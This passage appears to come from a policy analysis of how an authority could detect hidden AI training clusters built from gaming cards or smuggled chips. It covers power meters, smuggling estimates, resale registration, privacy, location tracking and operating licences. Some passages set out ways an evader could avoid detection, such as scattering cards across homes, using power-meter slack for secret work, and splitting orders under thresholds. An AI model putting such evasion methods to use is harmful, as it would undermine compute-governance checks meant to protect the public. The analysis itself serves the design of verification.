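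They caution that the 10,000 figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also depends on nobody trying to hide. An evader could put the chips in a building that already uses a lot of power, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

The study excludes consumer chips, and including them changes two of its conclusions. One is about electricity use. An RTX 5090 can draw 575 watts, and the example cluster needs between 2,400 and 4,700 of them, depending on how one measures their performance. The cards alone would use 1.4 to 2.7 megawatts, and cooling and other computer parts might bring the total to between 2 and 4 megawatts. A cluster of gaming cards is therefore easier to notice than an equivalent cluster of H100s, but it is still well below the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

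If every new AI chip goes to a monitored site, the authority needs to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. But a single-unit limit deliberately leaves weaker chips on open sale, so new hidden clusters can appear at any time and the authority has to keep searching.

Scattering the cards removes most of the physical signs. If the evader puts five cards in each of 600 homes, each home uses about 2.9 kilowatts more, as much as two electric heaters. Running day and night, the cards add about 2,000 kilowatt-hours a month to each home's use, roughly double what a typical American home uses in total. The electricity company could see the increase, but an electric car, a heat pump or a cryptocurrency miner might explain at least part of it.

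Purchases of other equipment sometimes reveal a cluster better than purchases of cards. Thousands of people buy one graphics card, but hardly anyone buys 375 server frames that hold eight cards each, along with the power supplies and fast network switches to connect them. Makers of such frames have few customers, so an authority could ask them to report large orders without affecting people who buy cards for gaming. An evader could avoid the frames by building ordinary desktop computers, but the links would be slower and the assembly would take much more work.

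A hidden cluster might also be found through the people who work on it. Small sites need few staff, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, so fewer people can reveal them. But a project that trains a large model on gaming cards also needs engineers who can make slow links work, and there aren't many of them. Two of the eight proposals would monitor where AI researchers are employed. Rewards for informants might help too. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) recommends paying people who report export violations, following an American financial-crime programme that gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalty. Rewards would work for hidden clusters only if accumulating cards without telling the authority were itself an offence.

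### What a power meter can prove

Electricity use is better evidence that computers are running than of what they are computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied a declared data centre whose owner might be doing secret work alongside the work it has reported. An inspector has a meter on the power supply that the owner can't tamper with. The meter measures total energy:

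energy = declared operations × energy per operation + hidden operations × energy per operation + overhead

The energy an operation uses depends on the precision of the numbers, their values, where the chip stores them and the voltage, all of which the owner controls. Suppose the declared work could legitimately take anywhere from 100 to 150 units of energy. An owner who does it with 100 can use the other 50 for secret work without the total looking suspicious. If the secret work uses a number format that needs less energy per operation, those 50 units may be enough for as many operations as the declared work took.

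Time also limits the secret work, which has to fit into whatever time the declared work leaves free. But an owner who declares 16-bit work can do the secret work with 8-bit numbers, which Nvidia's A100 processes twice as fast. The owner can then do as many secret operations in half the machine's time as the machine could do in all of its time at 16-bit precision.

Kimpson and colleagues express their result as β, the largest amount of hidden work that the meter readings can't rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do at the declared precision. From measurements on A100s, they calculate that β is at most 1.16. There may be no real schedule of work that reaches this limit, but they found one that hides at least 0.41. If the inspector can impose further conditions, such as rerunning the declared work at the settings the chips were using, β falls to 0.059.

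If H100s behaved like A100s, the owner of a declared cluster of 1,000 could hide the work of at least 410 of them from anyone monitoring only the cluster's power use. Under the strictest conditions, the owner could still hide the work of 59, nearly four times the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would allow without monitoring. The calculation also assumes that the meter is perfect and that the owner really did the declared work.

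This doesn't help find an undeclared cluster, because such a cluster has no trusted meter and no declared work to subtract. This does matter for businesses that an authority investigates by mistake. For example, a film company can't prove from its electricity bill that it uses its graphics cards only to make films.

### What smuggling shows about detection

Smugglers of data-centre chips have already tested this kind of detection. CNAS estimates that they moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, although the true number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, such as the number of front companies or the size of their orders, and repeats the calculation many times to produce a range of totals. The simulation covers two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small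 lots from resellers in other countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies that buy large lots directly from manufacturers and re-export some of the chips. The estimate extrapolates from known cases, so it depends on how typical those cases are.

Building on this work, Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3 percent of the world's stock, twice the share that would remain unlocated under Plan A's target. An estimate based on chips leaving legal supply chains gave about 530,000, and one based on chips on sale in China gave about 700,000. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which is largely a guess even for the most valuable chips in the world. Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate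 fraud. It gives the plausible range as 10 to 80 percent in the main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note.

The Super Micro case is the largest known, and the formula fits it poorly. Prosecutors allege that the servers went through an intermediary that had no room to store or use most of what it ordered. Epoch AI estimates that the case involved about 80,000 chips, which is 10,000 servers at eight chips each. If each server had carried an independent 0.1 percent risk of exposure, the chance that none would be exposed would have been about 1 in 22,000. If the allegations are true, the risks were far from independent, because the same intermediary provided cover for the whole operation.

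BIS eventually put a hold on shipments to the intermediary, long before the charges became public in March 2026. Other cases came to light in different ways. The broker who sold 2,400 H100s through Malaysia had placed a $120 million order, large enough that Nvidia had to inspect the site, but he fooled the inspectors, as described earlier. Journalists rang sellers in China and photographed their stock. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Listings for whole servers had an average stock of about 1,200 chips.

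Researchers have also found smaller deals in public records. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips in about six months of purchasing records from Chinese universities and research institutes, hidden inside much larger contracts. In trade records from 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth $13.4 million in total. The average shipment was worth about $270,000, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s. National trade statistics can also show discrepancies. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

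Nearly all the clues in these accounts came from orders, stock counts, advertisements and customs records. This favours a rule that creates such records over one that relies on satellites and electricity meters. But these records led to large operators far more often than small ones. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for 89 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, while the smallest entries are a student with six chips and a merchant with 60. Either smugglers seldom deal in small lots or the authorities seldom catch those who do. The C4ADS findings suggest that small lots are at least common enough to turn up in a search of public records.

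### From servers to gaming cards

Gaming cards would be harder to trace than servers. An exporter of H100s needs a licence and knows its customers, so a suspicious order stands out. Gaming cards go through thousands of shops to millions of law-abiding buyers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has claimed that there was no evidence of diversion, though Quartz reports that a senior Commerce Department official contradicted him. Huang has also argued that diversion would be easy to notice because an AI server weighs nearly two tons. A gaming card weighs about two kilograms, and 3,000 of them would fit in one lorry or could be sent separately as ordinary parcels.

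Trade statistics would also be of little use. At the launch price of about $2,000 each, the 2,400 RTX 5090s in the example cluster would cost $4.8 million, or 0.15 percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. The cards would not cross a border at all if the evader bought them at home.

Smugglers are also easier to find because they have to sell their chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through dealers, who need customers and therefore advertise. A government that buys gaming cards for its own cluster does not need to advertise. It could order a state-owned chain of shops to set aside a few cards from every delivery, and no single sale would look unusual.

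However, the evader needs two to five times as many gaming cards as they would H100s, along with more electricity and more people. A sale limit that worked would increase those numbers further. We can't tell from the smuggling evidence whether the advantages outweigh these disadvantages, because nobody has had a reason to hide a large purchase of gaming cards where buying them is legal.

Timing is a more serious problem. Epoch AI assumes that a quarter of smuggling eventually comes to light. In the Super Micro case, chips allegedly reached China in the spring of 2025, and prosecutors brought charges almost a year later. Late discovery still helps against smuggling, because prosecutors can fine the company and stop its next shipment. But the example cluster could finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days, and finding it a year later would not undo the run. The authority needs to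 notice the purchases while the evader is still collecting cards.

### Cafés, render farms and universities

Any search for large groups of graphics cards will mostly find people with a good reason to own them. Suppose a country has one hidden cluster and 5,000 ordinary sites with at least 50 powerful cards each. A test that identifies 95 percent of hidden clusters and wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent sites would produce 250 false alarms, so any given alarm would have less than a 0.4 percent chance of being the hidden cluster. At $5,000 a visit, inspecting every flagged site would cost about $1.25 million. A government could afford that, but it would be inspecting 250 innocent businesses, and looking for smaller clusters would add many more.

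Adding a second test helps only if the two make different mistakes. A render farm, which uses racks of computers to produce images for films, buys graphics cards in bulk, runs them at full power for days and has fast links to its storage. Tests for bulk orders, electricity use and networking gear would all flag it. The farm might also serve as a hidden AI cluster for part of the week. An inspector would learn more from its customers and invoices, and could ask it to re-render some frames to check whether the work takes as long as the company claims.

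An internet café is easier to recognise. Its cards are in separate computers at separate desks, and its electricity use rises in the evening when customers arrive. Having one card per computer is also poorly suited to training. Each copy of the earlier 10-billion-parameter model needs at least five gaming cards during training, and those cards would have to exchange data over the café's network in every training step. But each computer could run its own copy of a smaller, already trained model, so a café chain with 3,000 machines could serve as a hidden cluster for running such models every night after closing.

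Cryptocurrency miners resemble a hidden cluster in their bulk orders and constant power use, but an inspector can often tell the difference by opening a machine, because many miners connect their cards through very low-bandwidth links. A university's cards may be well connected and already doing AI research, so neither the equipment nor the software is suspicious in itself. The inspector would have to find out who is using the cards and whether several departments that each own 40 are running the same job.

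## Introducing the rule: existing chips, resale, privacy and cost

A sale limit applies only to chips that shops haven't sold yet. People already own many powerful graphics cards, and someone evading the limit can buy those second-hand. A government has to decide how to treat these cards before it can tell how much the limit will achieve.

### Cards that people already own

No public count of these cards seems to exist, so this estimate relies on assumptions. If 150 million gaming computers are in use worldwide and 1 to 3 percent of them contain a card above 0.3 H100e, such as an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, there are 1.5 to 4.5 million such cards. At an average of 0.37 H100e each, they would total 550,000 to 1.7 million H100e, or about half that by ordinary training speed. Even 550,000 H100e is more than twice the 225,000 H100e that would stay hidden if governments located 98.5 percent of the AI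 chips Epoch AI has counted. An evader building the example cluster of 1,000 H100e would need about 2,700 of these cards, less than 0.2 percent of even the low estimate.

Exempting existing cards from the rule costs nothing and upsets nobody, but waiting for them to wear out would not work, because the number of cards needed for a job could fall faster than the number still running. If a tenth of the remaining cards fail or are scrapped each year, 73 percent will still be running after three years. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, a job that takes 2,700 cards today will take 100 by then.

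Voluntary registration would mostly attract people with nothing to hide, so a list of registered gamers would be of little use. A list of businesses would help more. In the previous section's example, a search among 5,000 ordinary sites with at least 50 strong cards produced 250 false alarms. If 4,000 of those sites registered and accepted an occasional visit, a search of the other 1,000 would produce only 50. The visits matter because an evader could register too, perhaps as a film company.

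A buy-back would remove cards from circulation, but buying every card in the estimate at the RTX 5090's launch price of about $2,000 would cost between $3 billion and $9 billion. The evader would not sell, and many gamers would spend the money on a newer card. The authority would do better to buy only large second-hand lots. If a cryptocurrency miner closes down and offers 3,000 cards at once, the authority could buy them for about $6 million at the same price, which would keep enough cards to build the example cluster off the market.

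A cheaper option is to require owners to register existing cards only when they sell them. An evader who wants old cards has to get them from an owner, so the sale is the moment that matters. If a fifth of the cards change hands each year and owners report 70 percent of the sales, about 53 percent of the cards will be on the register after five years.

### When an owner sells a card

Export rules already apply to a chip after its first sale, but only abroad. Representative Huizenga's amendment of August 2025, in the text published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would have required a location mechanism before anyone exported a covered chip, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. The requirement would have applied to a Malaysian company selling used H100s to another company in Malaysia, but not to a sale between two companies in Ohio.

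A rule against hidden clusters also has to track chips after consumers buy them, because sale records otherwise go out of date quickly. If a fifth of the cards change hands each year and nobody reports it, about half the records will have the wrong owner listed after three years. That share falls to about 17 percent if owners report 70 percent of resales.

A private seller of a graphics card could register the sale much as sellers of used cars do in many countries. The seller would enter the card's serial number and the buyer's name on a website, the buyer would confirm, and the seller would get a receipt. Until then the authority would treat the seller as the owner, which gives the seller a reason to complete the registration. An online marketplace could do this automatically, since it already has the buyer's name and address. Cash sales are harder because a private seller can't tell whether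 a stranger's identity card is genuine, so the two might have to complete the sale at a shop or post office. The buyer of a used H100, which belongs in Tier 3 of the illustrative scheme, would also have to declare an address before taking the chip away.

Some sellers will cheat, for instance by selling a card secretly and reporting it stolen. Forty reported thefts among one dealer's customers would justify a visit, though a single theft is ordinary. A serial number on a sticker doesn't reliably identify the processor, because the workshops that rebuild gaming cards for AI can move a processor to another board. A cryptographic key inside the processor would solve this for new cards, but probably not for most old ones.

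### Makers outside the rule

Even a small supply of untracked cards would be enough for an evader. Suppose a country's shops sell a million cards above the limit each year. If 1 percent came from makers that ignored the rule, 10,000 cards would be untracked, nearly enough for four example clusters. The government should therefore place the legal duty on importers and shops, whoever made the card. If a maker refused to build in a key, the government could put its strong cards straight into a tier that requires inspections.

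This does not affect shops in countries without such a rule, and recent experience suggests buyers would find them. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, a podcast interview about the November 2026 export rule, the former White House official Chris McGuire describes how Southeast Asia became a smuggling hub. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. He says these countries took over the demand that had previously gone to China.

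Governments have some power over chipmakers that stay outside the scheme, because most of them depend on the same few factories. According to ChinaTalk, the November rule also closes loopholes that had let Chinese companies get AI chips made at TSMC, Samsung and elsewhere. A group of governments could make tracking a condition of using those factories. That would not work on Huawei, which has a separate manufacturing chain and already makes data-centre chips stronger than 0.3 H100e, so a rule meant to prevent hidden clusters everywhere would need China's agreement.

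American trade associations worry about losing customers to such rivals. One association, the Information Technology Industry Council, warned that tracking could make American chip companies less competitive. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that tracking would increase exports. It argues that without tracking, the United States has to either block sales to whole regions, which pushes them towards Chinese chips, or tolerate smuggling. This argument is persuasive for a foreign cloud company that could not otherwise get a licence, but it doesn't apply to a gamer who can already buy an RTX 5090, because tracking would only add paperwork.

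### The surveillance dispute

Some critics of Plan A call its chip rules Orwellian or a "global panopticon". Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, responds by comparing them to the rules for controlled medicines. The duties fall on factories, large buyers and data centres, and most people would never notice them. He estimates that the rules would move chipmaking from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden to the 95th. The estimate is loose, since his first guess was from the 40th to the 75th and a chip expert he asked said the 20th to the 95th. He points out that people already accept more intrusive rules, such as those that make banks monitor ordinary payments for suspicious customers. He can fairly call some critics inconsistent, but that doesn't justify adding another intrusion.

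*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects instead that Plan A would let governments read people's exchanges with AI systems through taps on the optical cables in data centres. The plan promises some users that nobody will keep records of their requests, but the essay argues that nothing enforces this promise and that a government could drop it while keeping the rest of the plan. One of the planners replied that surveillance would be worse under most of the rival plans, since fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI. He added that Plan A would still work with much more private use. Another commenter then asked why China would agree to the version with the promise when it could have the same deal without it. That is hard to answer because the promise gives neither government any assurance about the other. Alexander concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts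 of the plan that concentrate power and leave out the parts that spread it.

A third dispute is whether tracking invades privacy. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that data-centre operators already record the temperature and power use of every chip, which reveals more than location does. It adds that companies would hold the location data and tell the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This describes the Chip Security Act as introduced. Under the committee's later version, companies would also report failed checks that they could not resolve, so the government would hear about innocent faults too.

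Alexander's defence is weaker when the duties apply to chips that individuals buy. His comparison covers individuals, since a pharmacy records every patient who buys Xanax, and few people call that a dictatorship. A record of who bought a top gaming card is arguably less sensitive. But patients don't have to report where they keep their pills, and a pill is gone once someone takes it, while a card may need a resale report years later. He also admits that the medicine rules cause missed prescriptions and occasional shortages, which affect patients as well as factories. So his defence supports recording the sale in the shop, and perhaps reporting resales, but not weekly location checks on a chip in someone's home or home inspections.

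The number of homes in the register depends mostly on the limit. At 0.3 H100e, the register would eventually include millions of gamers, while at 1 H100e it would include hardly any. A government that chose the lower limit could reduce the harm by keeping names from the officials who search the records. An independent office could replace each buyer's name with a code and release the name only when purchases under that code passed 16 H100e. Officials could still spot a large buyer, but they could not look up who on a given street owned a gaming computer. An evader with 63 false names would stay below the threshold under each one, so investigators would also need a way to see addresses, preferably with a judge's permission.

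### Reporting a location and stopping a chip

A chip can report its location without giving anyone the power to shut it off, though people who object to tracking often have a kill switch in mind. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund explains that a chip with ping software would keep working normally even after it was moved. Infobae treats this as a limit of the Chip Security Act, because the authorities might learn that a chip had reached China but be unable to switch it off.

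The Action Fund also claims that the bill forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes only doesn't require them, which leaves makers free to add them.

Reuters reported in 2025 that Representative Bill Foster was planning a law to track chips and to stop them from starting up without a licence. The Chip Security Act included only the tracking, and Foster plans to propose the operating licences in 2027.

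Chips would stop working when their operating licence expired, which a location check can't make them do. If each licence lasted a week, 1,000 H100s that went missing would stop within seven days, before they could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations, which would take them 12 days. Licences could also stop an offline cluster of gaming cards, which location pings would miss.

Mistakes would do far more harm with licences than with location checks, however. In the earlier example, 5,000 of 500,000 tracked chips stopped reporting each week for innocent reasons. Location checks would lead to 5,000 enquiries, whereas licences could shut down 5,000 chips whose owners had done nothing wrong. If the licensing servers failed, or an attacker took them over, every chip could stop. Extending the system to gaming cards would put millions of home computers at the same risk, and their owners would have to trust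 whoever ran it never to use it for anything else. Plan A proposes this power only over chips in data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten, the planners would accept cruder kill switches until the cryptographic version was ready.

### Objections from the industry and from China

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Supporters reply that working prototypes exist on H100s and that Nvidia has called software-based checks technically feasible to develop. Two people told Reuters that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips. The trade associations also wanted proof that the technology worked at global scale before any law required it. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can prove that without deploying the technology.

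Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia favours the supporters, and so does the company's decision in November to make some foreign customers use its tracking software. The association's statement is still fairly accurate for gaming cards, because nobody appears to have shown publicly that location checks work on cards in people's homes.

Infobae reports that in October Nvidia also called the known diversion of controlled products insignificant compared with the capacity China already has. Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e is hard to reconcile with that claim. Even if diversion were small relative to China's total, a rule against hidden clusters would still have to find clusters of 1,000 H100e.

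TRT World reports that China's top cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether location features could act as backdoors, giving the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia denied that they could. Its location software was optional at the time, and customers installed it themselves. American critics raise a similar fear by comparing tracking to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s device with a built-in key that let police read encrypted messages. The Action Fund responds that ping software can't read anyone's data, needs no new hardware and stays under the owner's control.

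The claim about hardware may be wrong for gaming cards, because some would need a new secure unit to hold a key. A customer who can inspect and remove the software has less to fear from it, but can also remove it to hide a chip. China could reasonably object even without a backdoor, because a server under American control would list where its chips were. Under an agreement, each side could run its own landmarks and check the tracking software's source code. The United States would want the same rights over Huawei's chips.

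### Who pays

No source gives the full cost of such a rule. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report, says that the Chip Security Act could create new compliance costs for Nvidia, but doesn't estimate them. Alexander guesses that Plan A's rules would raise the price of AI chips by a few percent, and notes that the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, falling prices would offset a 3 percent increase in about a month.

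The amount people pay varies widely around that average. The table applies the illustrative duties to five of them, first with the rule starting at 0.3 H100e and then at 1 H100e.

| | Rule starts at 0.3 H100e | Rule starts at 1 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | builds in keys and runs a service to check them | the same |
| Retailer | records every buyer of a top gaming card | records large orders and a few unusual machines |
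| Gamer with an RTX 5090 | shows identification and reports a resale | nothing |
| University laboratory with eight H100s | weekly checks, explanations and occasional visits | the same |
| Person running models on a 512 GB Mac Studio | shows identification and reports a resale | the same |

Makers would bear the first costs and pass on what they could. Nvidia has already created the post of chief compliance officer, CBS News reports. The Commerce Department's withdrawn export draft could have required a licence even for shipments below 1,000 chips unless the maker monitored the chips' use and prevented buyers from linking them, according to Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*, which cites Reuters. Large retailers have customer accounts and could record a serial number with each sale, but a small computer shop might stop stocking the strongest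 cards.

Gamers and retailers benefit most from the higher limit, but it also prevents the authority from adding up purchases of RTX 5090s. Someone could collect the 2,400 cards for the example cluster in about 220 orders, each just small enough to avoid the rule on large orders.

The higher limit does not help small laboratories that use H100s, because the chip's fast links put it in Tier 3 under either limit. Reporting takes more work per chip for a laboratory with eight chips than for a cloud company with 10,000. The laboratory may also have only one technician, who could be away when a firewall blocks the weekly check. A university could handle the reports centrally, and the authority could give small sites more time to explain missed checks.

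People who run models at home might lose the most under Plan A, though mainly because of a different rule. After 2030 the plan would end the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Astral Codex Ten calls this a real loss of freedom. Home users could keep the models they had, but would have to use a monitored data centre for newer ones. People who care about privacy would then value their own hardware more, and worry more about a rule that recorded who owned it.

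Taxpayers would pay for the inspectors. Transformer describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained, and the agency already struggles to police smuggling. If it also had to track millions of gaming cards without more staff, it might do both jobs badly.

### An order of introduction

Alexander says that the aim for now is to take "low-risk, reversible steps" that leave governments able to act decisively later. For a sale limit with location tracking, the steps could go in this order:

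1. **Measure first.** The authority pays a team to buy 300 strong cards quietly, from different sellers, and sees whether anyone notices. If each purchase had a 1 percent chance of exposing the team, it would escape only about 5 percent of the time, so a clean escape would suggest that the real chance is lower. The authority can resell the cards afterwards. It also invites large sites to register voluntarily.
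2. **Ask makers to put keys in their next gaming cards.** The key stays off unless the owner turns it on. This step has to start early because a new design takes two to three years, and a key that nobody uses does little harm.
3. **Check the location of data-centre chips.** This can begin with the companies that already use Nvidia's software, and a later government can tell them to remove it.
4. **Record sales above 1 H100e, and large orders of weaker cards.** The law expires after three years unless legislators renew it, and the authority then has to delete the records.
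5. **Lower the limit to 0.3 H100e and add resale reports.** The authority should do this only if a second round of test purchases, among sellers who keep such records, shows that they make a hidden buyer much easier to catch. If they don't, millions of gamers would be registering for nothing.
6. **Introduce operating licences last, and only in data centres.** The owners would need a way to keep working if the licensing servers failed, and an agreement between governments would have to settle who could refuse a licence and on what grounds. Once businesses and hospitals depend on chips that someone else can stop, removing the switch may require the consent of whoever holds it.
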